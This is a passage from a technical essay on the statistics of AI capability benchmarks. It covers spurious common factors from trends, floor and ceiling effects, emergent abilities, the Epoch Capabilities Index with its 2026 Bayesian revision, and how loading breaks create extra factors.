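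AI scores are not random walks. In a random walk, each row starts from the row before it, but a small model released in June can score far below a large one that another company released in May. Scores also have a minimum and a maximum, so they can't drift indefinitely. The rows are not independent either, because developers reuse data and methods from earlier models.

These differences weaken the result but don't remove it. In their 2024 paper, Onatski and Wang also studied series that drift back towards an average. In one case with 100 time periods, each series kept between 90% and 100% of its deviation from that average from one period to the next, and the first component's share of the variance was still 38%. They also found spurious factors in unrelated series that jump between 0 and 1, so neither bounded scores nor sudden jumps prevent the problem. However, the shares are erratic in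 small batteries. In simulations with 20 series, the first share typically differed from its theoretical value by more than a fifth, and most AI batteries have fewer than 20 tests.

A more important difference is that nearly all pairs of AI benchmarks correlate positively, whereas about half of all pairs of unrelated random walks should correlate negatively, because the walks fall as often as they rise. Something must therefore be raising the benchmark scores together, whether a single ability or separate progress in many areas. The theorem also doesn't hold when the data contain a few strong trending factors that are real, and a general capability that rises over time would be one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the AI factor is spurious, but it does show that a large first component is poor evidence of a genuine factor in data with strong trends, even when the standard criteria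 indicate one.

Differencing is hard to apply to AI models because a model has no obvious predecessor. An analyst could subtract GPT-4's scores from GPT-5's, but successive models often share few benchmarks, and subtracting one noisy score from another combines the noise in both. Raviv's *Beware of Spurious Factors* describes a less formal check, plotting the factor over time beside factors from random walks to see whether they look alike. This doesn't help much here, since a real capability factor would also rise over time. Researchers have instead regressed the scores on model size or release date, then looked for a common factor in the residuals.

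### Removing size and release date

Kearns removed the effect of model size from his 19 reasoning tasks, all from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to the logarithm of a model's parameter count, with the score from random guessing as its lower limit. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. He then correlated the residuals, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

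Kearns's results support a weaker claim than his conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. Three quarters of the average correlation remains after controlling for size, and size explains only 47% of the variation in his largest factor. Converting to logits is also enough by itself to lower that factor's share of common variance from 72% to 41%, a fall he attributes to including size.

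Zhu adjusted for release date instead, because most developers of frontier models don't publish parameter counts. The analysis used the 96 configurations on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a single factor accounts for 100% of common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to allow the first factor's share to change after the adjustment. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of common variance, and release date explained about half of its variation (R² = 0.505). When Zhu regressed each benchmark on date and repeated the analysis with the residuals, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

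The table compares these results with a date adjustment by Krakauer, who used five benchmarks.

| Study | Variable removed | Models | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | 19 | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | 19 | First component, share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Kearns | Model size | 4,395 | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
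| Kearns | Model size | 4,395 | First component, share of total variance | 62% | 49% |
| Zhu | Release date | 96 | First factor, share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per base model | Release date | 89 | First factor, share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

In all three studies, models that do well for their size or date on one test tend to do well on others. How much the trend contributes is much less certain. Before seeing the data, Zhu predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and reported the observed fall of 14.9 as a failed prediction. That near miss means little, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Zhu also acknowledges that the 15-point threshold came from misreading Kearns's drop from 72% to 41% as an effect of size.

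With one row per base model, the fall is 24.1 points. The difference from the main analysis likely arises because that analysis counts the same model at several effort settings. Those rows share a release date, so date can't explain the differences between them. A higher setting also tends to raise many scores at once.

The first factor's share of common variance is also an awkward measure of a trend. For 58 models with known training compute, removing date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two variables split their shared variance because later models are also larger. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing a second variable never restores any of the trend. The share can recover only if the smaller factors shrink proportionally more than the first. Average correlations, which Krakauer and Kearns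 report, are easier to interpret.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

A dominant factor can still leave out useful information. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. One of them, GDPval, rates models through head-to-head comparisons of their work on professional tasks.

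Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted the factors on four and made predictions for the fifth, repeating this until every group had been held out. Neither the hidden benchmark nor the held-out models could influence the factors. One set of predictions used only each model's average score on the eleven benchmarks, and another used three factors.

With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, the average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of one. A second linear method gave almost the same gain. The gain was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks (0.048), so the additional information in the three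 factors isn't specific to economic tasks.

The result reversed with two methods that combine many decision trees. Using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. These methods were already less accurate than ridge regression when they used only the average, and 96 rows is a small dataset for them, so the linear results deserve more weight. Even so, some of the gain in the linear results may come from curved relationships between benchmarks, which extra factors can partly approximate.

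This result doesn't necessarily contradict parallel analysis, which found only one factor, because this test sets a much lower bar. Parallel analysis required a second factor to have an eigenvalue above 1.57, and the observed value was 0.91. A factor well below that threshold can still reliably improve predictions. The test also left related benchmarks among the predictors. When Zhu hid one version of Terminal-Bench, for example, a harder version remained. Hiding all four economic benchmarks together would better show whether they measure anything the other benchmarks don't.

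The first of the three factors alone explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, far less than the plain average did. Rotation had probably spread general ability across all three factors. If so, the first of several rotated factors is a poor substitute for a single general index.

### The trend includes real progress

Adjusting for date removes real improvement, since later models have newer training data and better algorithms. Zhu stresses that the adjustment "does not treat time as noise". It measures what benchmarks have in common beyond what a model's date predicts.

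Whether to adjust for release date therefore depends on the purpose. A buyer choosing between models released in the same month needs to know how those models differ, and the trend across years is irrelevant. A forecaster wants to measure that trend, so an adjusted index would be useless.

Scores would rise together over time under either Burnham's deep explanation or his contingent one, so the shared trend does little to distinguish them. Correlations among models released around the same time are somewhat better evidence for the deep explanation, because time alone can't produce them. They aren't conclusive, though, since a company with more money can train a larger model and also buy better data for each separate skill.

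### What a common jump adds

A sudden improvement on every benchmark raises their correlations in the same way as a trend. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at c among models on the same side of a jump, and a fraction p of the models in the table come after it. If the jump raises both scores by h standard deviations, measured among models on the same side, it adds v = p(1 − p)h² to each benchmark's variance and to the covariance between them. The correlation becomes

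r = (c + v) / (1 + v)

If c = 0.6 and the jump is two standard deviations, the correlation is 0.71 when a tenth of the models come after the jump and 0.8 when half do. With half the models after the jump, the first component of ten such benchmarks has 82% of total variance, compared with 64% without a jump. The correlations therefore keep rising for some time after the jump as new models enter the table, even though nothing else has changed. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that AI capabilities are becoming more unified.

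The correlation rises just as much if the jump has several causes, as when a developer improves mathematics and coding through separate work and releases both improvements in one model. If only some benchmarks jump, then with the same numbers and half the models after the jump, those benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other, but their correlation with the rest falls from 0.6 to 0.42. This pattern can look like a second factor.

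Adjusting for release date only partly removes a jump, because a straight line fits a step badly. If releases are evenly spaced and the jump comes halfway through the period, the line removes 75% of the variance the jump added. If only the latest tenth of models come after the jump, the line removes just 27%. Most of a recent jump therefore stays in the residuals, where it looks like differences in general ability among models released around the same time.

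An analyst who knows when the jump happened can add a variable to the regression that is 0 for models before it and 1 for models after it. Zhu shows that, for each pair of benchmarks, regressing on date subtracts a term proportional to the product of their slopes from their covariance. A before-and-after variable instead subtracts a term proportional to the product of their jumps, which removes a common jump completely. It also removes any real gain in capability that came with the jump, so a forecaster would want to keep the size of each benchmark's jump as a separate result.

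## Score floors and ceilings, and the item response models that allow for them

The one-factor equation assumes that each extra unit of capability raises a benchmark's score by the same amount for weak and strong models. That can't hold near the ends of the scale, because no score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The error is small while models score in the middle of a benchmark's range, and largest after a jump, when the newest models are close to the ceiling on most benchmarks in the battery.

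### Equal steps in capability, unequal steps in score

Take three benchmarks whose scores depend on a single capability C and nothing else. On each of them the expected score follows the logistic curve

σ(C − D) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the expected score is 50%. The difficulties are 0, 4 and 8. The table gives the expected scores, in percent, of five models whose capabilities are four units apart.

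| Capability | Easy (D = 0) | Medium (D = 4) | Hard (D = 8) | Mean | Rise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 17.3 | – |
| 4 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 50.0 | 32.7 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 32.7 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.6 |

The steps from 4 to 8, 8 to 12 and 12 to 16 are equal, but they raise the mean score by about 0.33, about 0.17 and less than 0.01. Someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that progress had halved and then stopped.

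PCA does no better, since it also adds up scores with fixed weights. Fitted to models with capabilities spaced evenly between −4 and 12, PCA gives a first component that rises by 1.47 from capability 4 to 8 but by only 0.77 from 8 to 12.

The slowdown comes from the set of benchmarks used. Adding a fourth benchmark with a difficulty of 12 makes the two steps almost equal again, at 25.0 and 24.6 points. Evaluators can therefore avoid the problem for a while by continually adding harder benchmarks, but only if they also run them on older models, which they seldom do.

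Floors compress differences between weak models in the same way. They are often above zero, because random guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate and rescales, so that 25% becomes 0% and 40% becomes 20%. Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the ceiling below 100%.

### One capability that looks like several

PCA finds three components in the example, even though capability has one dimension and the scores contain no noise. With the same evenly spaced models, the easy and medium benchmarks correlate at 0.78, as do the medium and hard ones, but the easy and hard ones correlate at only 0.50. The first component accounts for 80% of total variance, the second for 17% and the third for 4%.

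The easy and hard benchmarks correlate weakly because they distinguish between models in different capability ranges. Below a capability of 3, the easy score rises with capability while the hard score stays at zero. Between 3 and 5, nearly all the change is in the medium score. Above 5, the hard score rises while the easy score stays near 100%. A straight line can't describe the relationship between the easy and hard scores, so PCA uses a second component to approximate the curve.

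That second component is the easy score minus the hard score. It is −0.95 for a model with a capability of −4, rises to 0.93 at a capability of 4, and falls back to −0.95 at 12. Plotting it against the first component arranges the models in an arch, a pattern statisticians call the horseshoe effect. Ecologists see it in surveys of species along a gradient such as altitude. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes found the same shape in the voting records of US legislators (*Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, 2008).

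The psychologist George Ferguson pointed out in 1941 that tests of a single ability can appear to need several factors if some tests are easy and others hard. The extra factors became known as difficulty factors. Roderick McDonald and Kapoor Ahlawat argued in 1974 that this name was misleading, because the cause is the curved relation between ability and score. In the example, both the curvature and the differences in difficulty matter. If all three benchmarks had the same curve, their scores would be identical and PCA would find one component, however curved the relation was.

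Louis Guttman worked out the extreme case in 1950, in which each test switches from fail to pass at one level of ability. With n tests and equal numbers of people between successive thresholds, the k-th eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is

(n + 1) / (k(k + 1))

For ten such tests, the first three eigenvalues are 5.5, 1.83 and 0.92. The Kaiser rule would keep two factors. Parallel analysis with 156 models would also keep two, because the second eigenvalue exceeds even the largest from random data, which is about 1.45. Because difficulty factors aren't noise, these standard checks against noise don't protect an analyst from them.

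A jump in general capability then looks partly like a change in the model's profile of strengths. In the three-benchmark example, the step from 8 to 12 raises the first component by 0.77 and lowers the second by 0.96. An analyst who took both components at face value would report that the new model differs from its predecessor mainly in that profile, when only its general capability has improved.

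If scores had no noise, converting them to logits would solve this, because the logit of σ(C − D) is C − D, which is linear in C. But real tests have a limited number of questions, so their scores are noisy. On a 200-question test, going from 99% to 99.5% raises the logit by 0.70, while going from 50% to 50.5% raises it by 0.02. One lucky answer near the ceiling therefore changes the logit 35 times as much as one in the middle, and a perfect score has no finite logit.

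Difficulty factors probably don't explain most of the extra factors that AI researchers have reported. If they did, converting Kearns's data to logits should have increased the largest factor's share of common variance. The share fell instead, although rotation makes that comparison less clear. Burnham's second component looks suspicious because GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini sit at the same end. But he had already used logits, and the split between Claude and OpenAI models fits company priorities better than it fits an arch. Researchers can easily test any battery for a difficulty factor by plotting the second component against the first to look for an arch, and by checking whether the second component's weights follow the order of the benchmarks' difficulties.

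### A smooth gain that looks sudden

Bounded scores can also exaggerate changes in capability. Suppose that all three benchmarks had a difficulty of 4. The mean score would then rise by 12 points as capability rose from −2 to 2, by 76 points from 2 to 6, and by 12 points from 6 to 10. Steady progress would look like a long period of slow improvement, a sudden jump, and another slow period. A battery is prone to this if its designers chose all the benchmarks at about the same time to be just out of reach of the best models.

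A single benchmark can behave this way too, and researchers have long disputed whether this alone explains the apparent jumps in language models' abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. People worried that nobody could have predicted the larger model's ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

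Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric often creates the jump. Language models produce answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of an exact match on an L-token answer is roughly p^L. Accuracy therefore jumps while p rises smoothly, as it does under GDP.pdf's all-or-nothing grading.

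They tested this in three ways. They scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong instead of by accuracy, and the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

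This is strong evidence that many sudden jumps in scores don't require a sudden change inside the model, but it doesn't settle whether the jumps matter. Jason Wei argued in a 2023 blog post that people who ask for a sum want the right number, so exact match, unlike partial credit, measures what they care about. His 2022 paper had also reported that models' predictions on several tasks improved steadily while accuracy was still at chance, so the two sides agreed that gradual improvement can precede a jump in accuracy.

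*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots benchmark scores against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Scores on several benchmarks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. This is the best evidence against the claim that the choice of metric explains all sudden jumps in performance.

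*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) addresses multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the probability that the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. The probability of the right option rises fairly predictably with scale, but the probabilities of particular wrong options don't, so accuracy is hard to forecast even when the underlying improvement is smooth.

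Other results from 2025 suggest that training helps explain the jumps. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same extra training on material relevant to the test. Abilities then appeared at smaller scales, and the emergent pattern gradually faded. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. At a given size, some runs learned the task and others failed, and the proportion that succeeded changed gradually with scale. A researcher who trained only one model per size would have seen a jump at an arbitrary point. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of the cases they re-examined.

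A leap on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a jump in general capability. Simultaneous leaps on benchmarks of very different difficulty are much better evidence, because smooth progress would reach the steep parts of the benchmarks' curves at different times, whereas a jump in general capability would raise all their logits at once.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

An item response model builds the S-shaped curve into the index instead of trying to straighten the scores beforehand. Educational testers developed these models so that they could compare students who had taken different exams. The ECI uses one that relates the expected score of model m on benchmark b to three quantities:

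score(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination α_b sets how steeply the expected score rises near that difficulty. When α_b is 1, the formula gives the curve from the three-benchmark example.

Epoch AI illustrates discrimination with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a discrimination of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. At the recent frontier pace of 14 ECI points a year, going from 20% to 80% would take two and a half years on WeirdML (about 35 points) and eleven months on ARC-AGI (about 13 points). The rise on ARC-AGI would look like a breakthrough on a chart of scores, even though capability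 was growing at the same rate in both cases.

Discrimination mostly reflects how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for a benchmark limited to 1,000 questions. Questions of about equal difficulty measure capability precisely within a narrow range, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wide range but with more noise, because there are few at each level.

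Averaging over questions also limits how well one curve can fit a benchmark's scores. Suppose half of the questions have a difficulty of 0 and the other half 8. As capability rises from 2 to 6, the expected score rises only from 44% to 56%, and a single logistic curve can't reproduce this plateau in the middle. Standard item response models avoid this by giving each question its own curve. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because evaluators often don't publish results for individual questions.

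### Choosing an origin and a unit

The analyst has to choose the unit and origin of the capability scale. The unit is arbitrary, as in the one-factor equation. The origin is also arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences C_m − D_b unchanged.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. This put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, with o1-mini above GPT-4 by about half the gap between them. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks barely changed the results.

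A third assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the curve is logistic. Once the origin and unit are set, this assumption determines the sizes of the differences between models. Stretching the top half of the capability scale and bending every curve to match would give the same predictions but change some of those differences. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That claim depends on the assumed curve much more than the order of the models does.

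The data provide only a weak check on the assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. This difference is far too small to choose between them. The two curves differ mainly at the ends, which is where a model's scores lie after a jump.

### How shared benchmarks link old models to new ones

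Suppose an old model scores 88% on the easy benchmark from the first example and 12% on the medium one. A new model scores 98.2% on the medium benchmark and 50% on the hard one. They share only the medium benchmark, where the logits of their scores are −2 and 4. If that benchmark's discrimination is 1, the new model is six units more capable.

This comparison is fragile because it relies on a score close to the ceiling. If the new model had scored 99% instead of 98.2%, its logit would have been 4.6 and the estimated gap would have been 6.6 units. The hard benchmark's estimated difficulty would also have risen by 0.6, because nothing else links that benchmark to the rest of the scale.

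A third model might score 88% on the medium benchmark and 12% on the hard one. The medium benchmark would then place it four units above the old model, and the hard benchmark would place it two units below the new one. The total gap is still six units, but no step relies on a score above 88%. Such intermediate models are available when progress is spread over many releases, but not when performance jumps suddenly. The ECI therefore measures a large gain less precisely when it comes in a single jump.

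Developers can fill the gap later by releasing smaller versions of a new model. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 nano at about 139 and GPT-5 mini at about 142, depending on their reasoning settings. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 nano scored 8% and GPT-5 mini scored 19%. GPT-5 mini also scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems, so the two tests together place it well away from any floor or ceiling.

### The least-squares fit

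Ho and colleagues estimated 253 free parameters from their 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, then adjusted them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large parameter values kept the estimates from drifting. The fit takes a few seconds.

The average squared error is 0.0098, so a typical prediction misses by about 10 percentage points. That is good for one number per model, but the error is as large as many of the gaps people discuss when a company releases a new model. The fit is better on widely used benchmarks, with an average R² of 0.81 for those with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25.

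The remaining errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the predictions were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images to test geography, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. That interpretation is consistent with the second component Burnham found in much the same data.

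They also tested whether developers had inflated the index by training towards well-known benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading developer had publicly reported a score on it, then estimated capabilities separately from nine such benchmarks and from ten others, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, or about a fifth of a year of progress at their estimated frontier rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. The test can't rule out a moderate effect, and it would miss any training that helped on both sets.

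The index rose by about 0.6 units between an early version of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by about 1.0 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual. They also warn that estimates for early models rest on few scores. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is a reason to be cautious about comparisons with early models.

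### The Bayesian revision of 2026

Ho and colleagues improvised the original error bars by moving one model's capability until the fit's total error grew by 5% and drawing the bar to that point. These bars don't correspond to any particular probability. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

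A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a range of plausible values for each parameter, and uses the data to narrow it. The result is a probability distribution for each parameter. Epoch AI reports the mean of each model's distribution as the model's ECI, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The table compares the two versions.

| | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI, from November 2026 |
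|---|---|---|
| Curve | Logistic | Logistic |
| Method | Least squares with a penalty | Bayesian model with a beta likelihood |
| Assumed noise | The same at every score | Differs by benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Models included | At least four scores | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Scale | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
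| Uncertainty | Change that raises total error by 5% | 90% credible interval |

The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and very wide. The priors for discrimination are more informative, because the model estimates how much discrimination usually varies from all benchmarks together. A new benchmark with few useful scores then gets a discrimination near the typical value, with a wide interval, instead of an extreme value that happens to fit.

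The beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, so it suits scores. If μ is the expected score, Epoch AI sets the standard deviation of the actual score to

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the noise falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95% and to 2 points at 99%. This is the same scatter as on a test with 25 independent questions. Real benchmarks are usually longer than that, but scores also scatter because models have different strengths.

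This changes how precisely a nearly saturated benchmark can measure capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* combines the ECI's curves with noise that is the same at every score. In its example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and 95% implies 176 ± 4. If the noise shrinks towards the ceiling, as Epoch AI assumes, the margin at 95% is about 1.7. The post notes that real scores scatter less at the extremes, so Epoch AI's assumption is probably more accurate.

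Trusting high scores more makes capability estimates sensitive to how perfect scores are recorded. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes perfect scores to 0.999 and zeros to 0.001. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's discrimination and a noise level of 10 points, a perfect score taken alone makes the most likely capability about 21 points higher than the benchmark's difficulty. The gap would be about 17 points if Epoch AI recorded the score as 0.99, and about 23 if it used 0.9999. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but a strong new model may have many perfect scores, which all shift its estimate in the same direction. Tim H (2026) publicly criticized this sensitivity less than two weeks after the revision, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Least squares was less sensitive because it treats a difference of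 0.1 or 0.9 percentage points as negligible anywhere on the scale.

The anchors also affect the intervals. Epoch AI rescales every draw from the distribution to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their fixed values, which leaves those two models with no uncertainty. The distance between them sets the unit, so any error in that distance stretches or shrinks the whole scale. If the true gap were 5% smaller than the estimate, a model at 170 would belong at about 172. The intervals include this uncertainty, which is one reason they widen as the frontier moves away from the anchors.

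Intervals help distinguish real gains at the frontier from noise. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1, so the rise between them is very unlikely to be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March 2025 with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3, which overlaps with both o1's and that of o3, released weeks later (145.3 to 148.5). Two models can still differ when their intervals overlap. The Bayesian version allows a better test, which is to compute the difference between the two models in every draw and see how often it is positive.

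### What a large jump still breaks

Suppose a developer releases a model that is 20 ECI points better than any before it. It may not qualify for the index at first. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's discrimination, only models within about 10 points of the benchmark's difficulty score between 10% and 90%. With WeirdML's discrimination, the range is about 27 points either way. If fewer than four benchmarks are hard enough, the index omits the new model until evaluators run more tests. This rule is sensible because an estimate based only on saturated scores would be almost meaningless, but it means that a model missing from the chart may be a very strong one.

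Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, because even the best models score close to zero on them before the jump. If a model with an ECI of 150 scored 2% on a new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 169 with ARC-AGI's discrimination and about 199 with WeirdML's. Scores near zero can't distinguish these cases, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

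When a later model scores 50% on that benchmark, its capability should equal the benchmark's difficulty, so the same result could mean a gain of 19 points or of 49. Results from other benchmarks and from weaker models narrow the range over time, so the estimated size of a past jump can change. The Bayesian version represents this uncertainty better by giving a wide interval at first, but it can't supply the missing information. Epoch AI notes that capability, difficulty and discrimination are so strongly correlated in the fit that a standard sampling method needs about 12,000 draws per chain. This suggests that different combinations of the three often fit the data about equally well.

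Faulty answer keys add to the problem by lowering the highest score a model can be expected to reach. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. On a logistic curve with ARC-AGI's discrimination, that score corresponds to a capability 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however much more capable the model is. The equation has no parameter for a lower ceiling, so old benchmarks lower the capability estimates of the best models unless the analyst rescales the scores first.

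A jump also changes what the index measures. Nearly saturated benchmarks carry less information, so the estimate depends more on the few that remain hard. For example, suppose a new model scores 95% on eight benchmarks and 50% on two others, and all ten have equal discrimination and equal noise at a score of 50%. Those two benchmarks determine about 87% of the model's estimated capability under least squares, and about 57% under Epoch AI's beta likelihood. If both test advanced mathematics, the ECI of a frontier model is largely a mathematics score, while the ECI of an older model reflects all ten subjects.

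That would be harmless if capability had one dimension, as the model assumes. Epoch AI concedes that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one, so a model might have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. These indices help reveal a jump confined to one field if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. Item response models with several dimensions drop the assumption of a single dimension, but they need more data to fit.

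Finally, the result depends on how evaluators group their questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions roughly double weight without adding any information. Suppose five equally informative benchmarks contribute to a model's score, and a new version improves by 10 points on one of them and not at all on the others. The index rises by 2 points. If the evaluator had published that benchmark in two halves, the index would have risen by 3.3. The Bayesian version has the same flaw, and its credible interval would also become too narrow, because it would count the two halves as independent evidence. Fitting the model to individual questions would fix the weighting, but evaluators would have to release far more detailed results than most do now.

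## When new models change how benchmarks move together

Item response models can fit a curved relationship between capability and score, but like the linear model, they assume that each benchmark relates to capability in the same way for every AI model. A loading break violates this assumption. Suppose we test AI models on two mathematics benchmarks and two recall benchmarks, each with a loading of 1, and a developer trains a new model with a method that improves only mathematics. The new model scores 3 units higher than its predecessor on both mathematics benchmarks and the same on both recall benchmarks.

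Because the loadings are equal, a factor method weights the four benchmarks equally, and the factor rises by the average gain, 1.5. A gain of 1.5 on every benchmark would have raised it by the same amount. The one-factor equation therefore predicts only half the actual gain in mathematics, and it predicts a gain in recall that did not happen.

The same scores could also mean that general capability rose by 3 but recall didn't rise with it, or that general capability didn't rise at all and the developer improved two narrow skills. A factor method estimates a rise of 1.5 because that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, which is 9, compared with 18 for a rise of 0 or 3. This is a convenient way to divide up the gain, but it isn't evidence about what changed inside the model.

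A single release can show that the old loadings no longer fit. If the benchmarks correlated at 0.9 among older models, and those models' capabilities had a standard deviation of 1, random variation would typically change the gap between two models on one benchmark by about half a unit. Here the prediction is off by 1.5 units on all four benchmarks. But we need several releases to distinguish a lasting change in the loadings from one model with an unusual profile.

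### How a break becomes an extra factor

Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, worked out what happens when an analyst ignores such a break and applies PCA to the whole table. Suppose one factor drives every score, and benchmark j has a loading of λ_j for old models and λ_j + b_j for new ones. Leaving out the noise, the scores are

x_ij = λ_j f_i for old models

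x_ij = (λ_j + b_j) f_i for new models

Now define a second variable, f*_i, which equals f_i for old models and −f_i for new ones. One equation then covers every model:

x_ij = (λ_j + b_j/2) f_i − (b_j/2) f*_i

The two terms in b_j cancel for an old model, leaving λ_j f_i, and add up for a new model, giving (λ_j + b_j) f_i. This equation has constant loadings but two factors. PCA also assumes constant loadings, so it produces two factors even though one is enough for each group of models.

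The same reasoning works for any number of factors. The part of the covariance matrix that comes from r factors has r independent directions before the break and r after it. For the whole table, this part is a weighted average of the two, so it can have up to 2r independent directions. With k breaks, it can have up to (k + 1)r.

In the four-benchmark example, suppose all models trained with the new method have loadings of 2 on mathematics and 0 on recall. A rise of 1.5 in capability then produces the gains of 3, 3, 0 and 0. Suppose also that half the models in the table are new, and that capability has the same average and spread in both halves. In a PCA on the standardised scores, the first component then explains 72% of the total variance and the second explains 28%. The second eigenvalue is 1.1, so the Kaiser rule would keep both components.

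The second component contrasts mathematics with recall. It could be a separate reasoning factor or the result of a loading break, and plotting the two components against each other helps to tell which. If a loading break created it, the old models lie along one straight line and the new models along another, because each group still varies in only one way. If models have two separate abilities, the points form a cloud. The difference matters for forecasts because, with two abilities, a future model could improve at recall alone.

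Breitung and Eickmeier simulated data with one factor and raised every loading by the same amount, b, halfway through the sample. The original loadings varied around an average of 1, so adding b changed their relative sizes. With 50 series and 100 time periods, Bai and Ng's criterion estimated an average of 1.0 factors when b was 0.3, 1.2 when it was 0.5, and nearly 2 when it was 1. More data made overestimation more common. With 300 series and 300 periods, the criterion estimated two factors almost every time, even when b was 0.5.

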